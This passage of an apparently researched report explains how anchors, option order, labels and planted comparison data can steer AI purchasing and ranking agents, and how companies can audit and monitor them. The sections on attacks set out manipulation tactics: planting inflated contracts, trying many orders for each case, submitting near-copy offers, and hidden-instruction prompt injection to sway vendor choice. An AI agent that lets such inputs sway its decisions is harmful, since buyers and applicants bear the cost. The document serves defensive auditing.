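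The buyer can also ask the model for several estimates and average them. Jhang had the model give five estimates, each weighted by its likelihood, and used the weighted average. With openly random anchors, the average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. These two comparisons were descriptive. A preregistered test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant difference between one estimate and five.

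Averaging cancels independent errors, but the model writes all five estimates after reading the same anchor. If the anchor raises each estimate by $12,000, it raises the average by $12,000. Asking for several estimates can also change the estimates. In a later experiment on probability problems, requesting weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights in the average instead of ignoring them changed the results by less than 0.1 points.

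Jhang also tried unusual answer scales. In a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, using a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 cut the effect of an anchor from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. In a larger follow-up, smaller scales made models less likely to repeat a number from the prompt, but also less accurate. So a defence that only stops the model from copying the anchor can leave the buyer with a worse estimate.

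### Recording an estimate before the quote arrives

An estimate that the model makes before it sees a number can't depend on that number. This protects the judgement only if the model doesn't revise the estimate later. In the T-shirt experiment described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 named its own price before someone suggested another, but it still adopted nearly every plausible suggestion after one challenge.

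Cohen and Hage-Youssef found GPT-5.4 Mini more resistant, but its resistance depended heavily on who made the suggestion. It switched to a price about 20% above its usual one in 67% of conversations when the suggestion came from McKinsey and in 15% when it came from an intern. The software therefore has to store the first estimate outside the conversation, where no later message can change it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy a year of lift maintenance, and a supplier quotes $130,000. The agent can't ignore the quote, because it has to accept or reject it. The company could arrange the decision as follows:

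1. Software prepares a file with the work required and the prices of comparable contracts. It leaves out the quote and all messages from the supplier.
2. A model with a fresh context estimates a fair price from this file. The software saves the estimate, $100,000, before it opens the quote.
3. The software compares the two numbers itself and accepts any quote up to 10% above the estimate, in this case $110,000.
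4. If the quote is higher, another call reads the supplier's reasons with the amounts removed and lists any work the estimate missed. A fresh call prices that work from independent data, and the software adds the result to the estimate. If the quote is still too high, a person decides.

The benefit is clearest in comparison with an agent that sees the quote while it estimates. Let *E* be its estimate without the quote, *a* its anchoring index and *m* the margin it allows above its estimate. A quote of *Q* changes the estimate to *E* + *a* × (*Q* − *E*), so the highest quote that the agent accepts is

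*E* × (1 + *m*) × (1 − *a*) / (1 − (1 + *m*) × *a*)

With an estimate of $100,000 and a margin of 10%, this is $110,000 if *a* is 0, about $118,000 if it is 0.4, and about $143,000 if it is 0.7. If *a* exceeds 0.91, the formula has no upper limit, because each extra dollar on the quote raises the acceptable price by more than a dollar. In practice there would still be a limit, because models give less weight to implausible prices. By recording the estimate first, the company sets *a* to zero for the quote.

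The studies above support parts of this design, but none tested all of it. The agent will also reject a fair quote if the comparable contracts leave out something that makes this job more expensive. A confident estimate doesn't guarantee against this error, since Owusu and Feldman found that confidently wrong models resist anchors as well as accurate ones do.

### Attacks that the recorded estimate doesn't stop

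A supplier who can't influence the estimate through the quote may try to change the comparison data. Suppose the file contains five genuine contracts priced at $92,000, $96,000, $100,000, $104,000 and $108,000, and the supplier manages to add inflated contracts at $160,000 each, perhaps by publishing them through related companies. The table shows the highest quote the company would accept if the estimate is the mean or the median of the prices.

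| Planted contracts | Limit using the mean | Limit using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| 1 | $121,000 | $112,200 |
| 3 | $134,750 | $116,600 |
| 5 | $143,000 | $147,400 |

The supplier needs to plant three contracts to get the $130,000 quote accepted if the company uses the mean, but five, as many as there are genuine ones, if it uses the median. The median therefore helps only while most of the data are genuine. The company can make planting harder by using its own invoices, counting related sellers as one source, and fixing the data before it announces the contract.

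The supplier might also learn that the company accepts any quote up to 10% above its own estimate, and then quote just under $110,000 for work it would have done for $95,000. The company can reduce this loss by comparing several bids or by negotiating within that margin instead of accepting the quote automatically.

Last year's price is a less obvious problem because it looks like the company's own data, but the supplier set it. If each new estimate repeats the last contract price, a supplier who always quotes 10% more can raise the price from $100,000 to $133,100 in three renewals, even if every estimate is recorded before the agent sees the new quote.

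## Testing a working pipeline and watching it

As the example of last year's price shows, it isn't always obvious who controls a number in the prompt. A test for steering therefore starts with a list of everything in the prompt and who can change it. For a pipeline that buys printer paper, the list might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Who may control it | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the offers | The platform, or suppliers through their submission times | Swap two offers, each keeping its label |
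| Labels | Whoever maintains the template | Exchange the labels and leave the offers in place |
| Set of offers | Anyone who can submit a bid | Add a weak offer, or a near copy of another |
| Earlier score or verdict | An upstream model | Raise it, lower it, remove it |
| List price or last contract price | The supplier | Raise it, lower it, remove it |
| Format of a number | The supplier | Write "4.8 out of 5" as "9.6 out of 10" |

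Testers can easily overlook how the set of offers affects a decision. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every option added to a question changed Jev's odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival. A paraphrased copy of an option took some of that option's probability, so a seller might weaken a competitor's offer by submitting near copies of it. The format of a number matters too. When Buecheler and colleagues showed Jev the same rating in two formats, it chose the product with "4.8 out of 5" in only 21% of trials in one product category and 42% in the other.

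An auditor can also search for influences that nobody has thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 sample cases and suggest features that might affect a decision. For each feature, they compared decisions on two versions of hundreds of applications, one with the feature and one without. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. As in the hotel study, an auditor has to compare decisions instead of relying on the model's explanations.

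Varying one field at a time makes the cause of a change clear. Randomizing many fields at once, as Allouah and colleagues did in their mock shop, gets more information from each call and lets you express effects as equivalent changes in price. But it took them about 4,000 pages per language model, and the results depend on the statistical model being right.

### Close cases and changed decisions

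The test cases should be real decisions in which the leading options are close, because *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order mostly affects which of its few top-ranked options a model picks. An auditor can find these cases by averaging the log-odds over both orders, since the log-odds from a single order reflect both merit and position bias.

Pairs of identical candidates are a poor substitute because models can often identify them as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such comparisons were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. The researchers also planted known differences in the rankings to check that their method could detect an effect. They recovered 0.48 places of a planted 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish a planted 0.10 from zero. A company can run the same check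 by giving one supplier a known advantage in a copy of its data.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) offer a useful template for the comparison in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*. They asked decision models questions about social stereotypes, each with two named groups and a "can't answer" option. They swapped the two groups, then swapped only the letters labelling them, and repeated many of the runs to measure random variation. The table shows how often the chosen answer changed on questions about rich and poor people.

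| Model | Groups swapped, letters fixed in place | Only letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Clef-flash | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Clef | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Laya | 28.8% | 8.7% |

The letters seem to explain most of the changes for the two Clef models, while position matters more for Laya. Only 0.52% of decisions changed across the repeated runs, so random variation can't explain the larger figures.

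Labels can also carry meaning. When the researchers replaced the letters with "poor", "rich" and "unknown", Laya kept its original answer in only 77.8% of cases. An auditor should therefore test the identifiers the pipeline uses, such as supplier names or database codes.

The test also has to use the live pipeline's settings. Reasoning made several models more consistent in earlier experiments, but it made Qwen3.5-9B less consistent in this study. Depending on the question category, the model changed 40% to 67% of its answers with reasoning and 18% to 27% without. Roy and colleagues make the same point about hiring systems, which they audit as a combination of model, prompt, screening rules and answer format.

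For each case, the auditor should record both the software's action and the score or probability, because a shift in score matters most near a threshold. The auditor should also keep the results for each presentation order separate. Mozo Quesada and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-9B with two sentences and the question of whether the first was more stereotypical. The model's output was "yes" almost every time, so its probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is about 0.5, which is also what a model with no preference would score.

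### How many cases a test needs

Small tests miss small effects. Suppose an auditor runs one set of cases with an offer listed first and a separate set with it listed second, and the offer wins about half the time. To detect a shift of *δ* in its selection share, each set (or arm) needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / *δ*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Each 0.25 is the variance of an outcome with a 50% chance.

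Using the same cases in both arms is more efficient, because differences between cases cancel out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired tests. For a decision with two outcomes, it comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *f* is the share of cases in which the decision changes. The last column below assumes that three-quarters of the changes go in the same direction.

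| Shift in selection share | Separate cases, per arm | Same cases in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 780 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 310 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 150 |
| 20 points | about 100 | about 70 |

If the changes nearly cancel out, pairing saves much less. Kotawala also warns that some standard calculators can give wrong answers. In one example the correct answer was 1,028 cases, but three of the five tools and formulas gave 515 when the user applied a common adjustment for pairing.

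Repeating a few cases many times does not replace testing more cases. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each programming task 13 times. Results from the same task were so similar that the 13 runs gave only as much information as about one to five independent runs, depending on the model and the outcome measured. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a test that needs 1,570 trials needs 1,570 different cases.

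Testing many fields also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but detecting a 5-point shift then requires a sample of about 2,660 per arm instead of 1,570.

If a test changes the decision in none of 300 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change the decision in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. This holds only for the arrangements tested. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that an audit can miss biases that the orders it uses don't reveal, so a company that defends itself with rotations should also test random orders. An attacker who can search will try many arrangements of the same case, so the auditor should too.

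### Repeating the test after an update

In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row when the official release replaced the preview version. The top row's effect on a product's score went from −0.071 to +0.586, which for identical products raises the top row's combined share from 48% to 64%. Row position was hardly worth exploiting in the preview, but it became so in the release. Although the products were the same, the best-selling desk lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

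A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment after about two months. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme change in GPT-4o. In May 2026, the model's verdicts strongly influenced the preferences of agents that adapted to them. In June, the same test on the same dated version found no influence in any of eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though eight results of exactly zero could also come from an undetected fault in the test.

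Pinning a model version helps only for a while and doesn't replace testing. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and don't always announce changes to hosted models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, the prompt template or the ranking of retrieved material changes. A short weekly run could also catch unannounced changes.

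*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of such changes:

drift = share of test cases whose outcome differs between two versions

Drift isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting mistakes. Checking for drift can also miss a new weakness, because an update might leave every answer the same in the usual order but make the model more sensitive to a swap. The company should therefore store each case in all its arrangements and compare how many decisions change between arrangements before and after the update.

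### Watching live decisions

Monitoring can reveal steering that a test missed, but only if the software records the order, labels, numbers, arrival times and model version for every decision. The company can then compare selection shares by position, label, submission time and supplier.

If the first of two offers wins 70% of the time, the model may favour that position, or the software may have sorted the offers by price and put the better one first. The company can find out which by randomizing the order in a small fraction of decisions. If the first offer also wins 70% of these, the model favours the position. If it wins 50%, the usual ranking was putting better offers first.

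An unbiased model would choose the first offer half the time, so this check needs only about 785 randomized decisions to detect a 5-point bias and about 50 to detect a 20-point one. A company that randomizes 2% of its decisions will need about 39,000 decisions in total to detect the smaller bias and 2,500 to detect the larger. A company with fewer decisions can rerun old cases with the options in random order without acting on the answers, which also avoids experimenting on job applicants. A company that already shuffles every list can run the check on its ordinary records.

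The randomized cases also show which suppliers benefit from their usual placement. If a supplier wins 58% of ordinary decisions and 47% of comparable randomized ones, its usual placement adds about 11 percentage points to its win rate. This could be innocent, for example if the software sorts by name and the supplier's name begins with A. A change to the sorting rule shortly before the supplier started winning, or bids that always arrive in the last minute, would be better evidence of exploitation.

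*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used cases with randomized order to estimate how position affected managers' ratings of AI-written responses, then adjusted the ratings from the part of the study that had not randomized the order. A company could correct past scores in the same way, but an average correction won't identify which individual decisions were wrong.

An attacker who searches for a different favourable order in each case can also go undetected in average shares. The company can check for this by rerunning each client's winning decisions with the options in random order. If winners normally win again 90% of the time but one client's do so only half the time, that client may be choosing its orders. Repeated requests with the same options in different orders are another warning sign.

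Anchors need a different check. The company can withhold the number in a random fraction of cases and see whether the decisions change. If they do, someone still has to judge whether the number should affect them.

### Known cases outside the laboratory

A limited search found no confirmed case of someone using order, labels or anchors to steer a deployed pipeline. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because the inputs would look normal and outsiders rarely have the records needed to prove that someone arranged them on purpose.

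The closest documented practice is publishing a "best of" list that puts one's own product first. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of about 10,000 web pages cited by AI assistants. Assistants recommended the company behind such a list about 4% of the time when they didn't cite the list and 7% when they did. Scrunch, which sells services in this field, estimated that a quarter to a third of the increase came from brands that were already becoming more popular. In 63.9% of the answers that cited such a list, the assistant recommended no company.

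The study doesn't show that first place on the list caused the increase, because these lists also describe their author's product favourably. Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* found that brands placed high in other people's lists were more likely to appear in ChatGPT's answers, but better-known brands would probably do well in both the lists and the answers. Research published by Search Engine Journal found that when Google's AI answers cited a self-ranked list, they left its author out of the recommendations about 69% of the time.

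Other real cases involve planted content or hidden instructions. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum to influence AI answers. In *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, Virji (2026) describes a form of prompt injection in which hidden instructions influence which vendors an assistant picks. These cases show that some sellers are willing to manipulate AI recommendations, but not that they use position or anchoring bias to do it.

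### Rules on hiring, ranking and prices

The existing rules below cover parts of the problem, but none specifically requires a swap test. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, comparing results by sex and by race or ethnicity. US regulators use a four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats it as a warning sign if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Position bias can cause such a gap if the order of candidates is linked to their group. If women always came second in pairs of equally good candidates, the bias of 0.5 used earlier would give them 38% of the places and men 62%, a ratio of 0.61. If men and women came first equally often, the tool could pass the audit even though order decided who got each job.

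The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and sets requirements for their accuracy, robustness and record-keeping, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay these requirements. The records could help an investigator reconstruct the order in which a model received the applications.

EU consumer law requires shopping search results to clearly disclose advertising or payment for a higher ranking. The rule protects consumers, so it may not cover a company's purchasing agent. It also won't help an agent that reads a data feed if the disclosure appears only on the web page. The Digital Markets Act also bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings.

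False anchors are easier to challenge under existing law. US Federal Trade Commission guidance treats an invented former price as deceptive, and EU rules generally require a shop that announces a discount to state the item's lowest price in the previous 30 days. A true but irrelevant number would probably break neither rule.

Buyers can also set rules by contract, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend making order-invariant scoring a condition of purchase. The condition has to cover every type of question, because Von's choice between options never changed with their order, but its yes-or-no answers still depended on which sentence came first. A contract could limit how many of the buyer's own close cases, as a share, are decided differently after reordering, and require the supplier to meet that limit again after every update.
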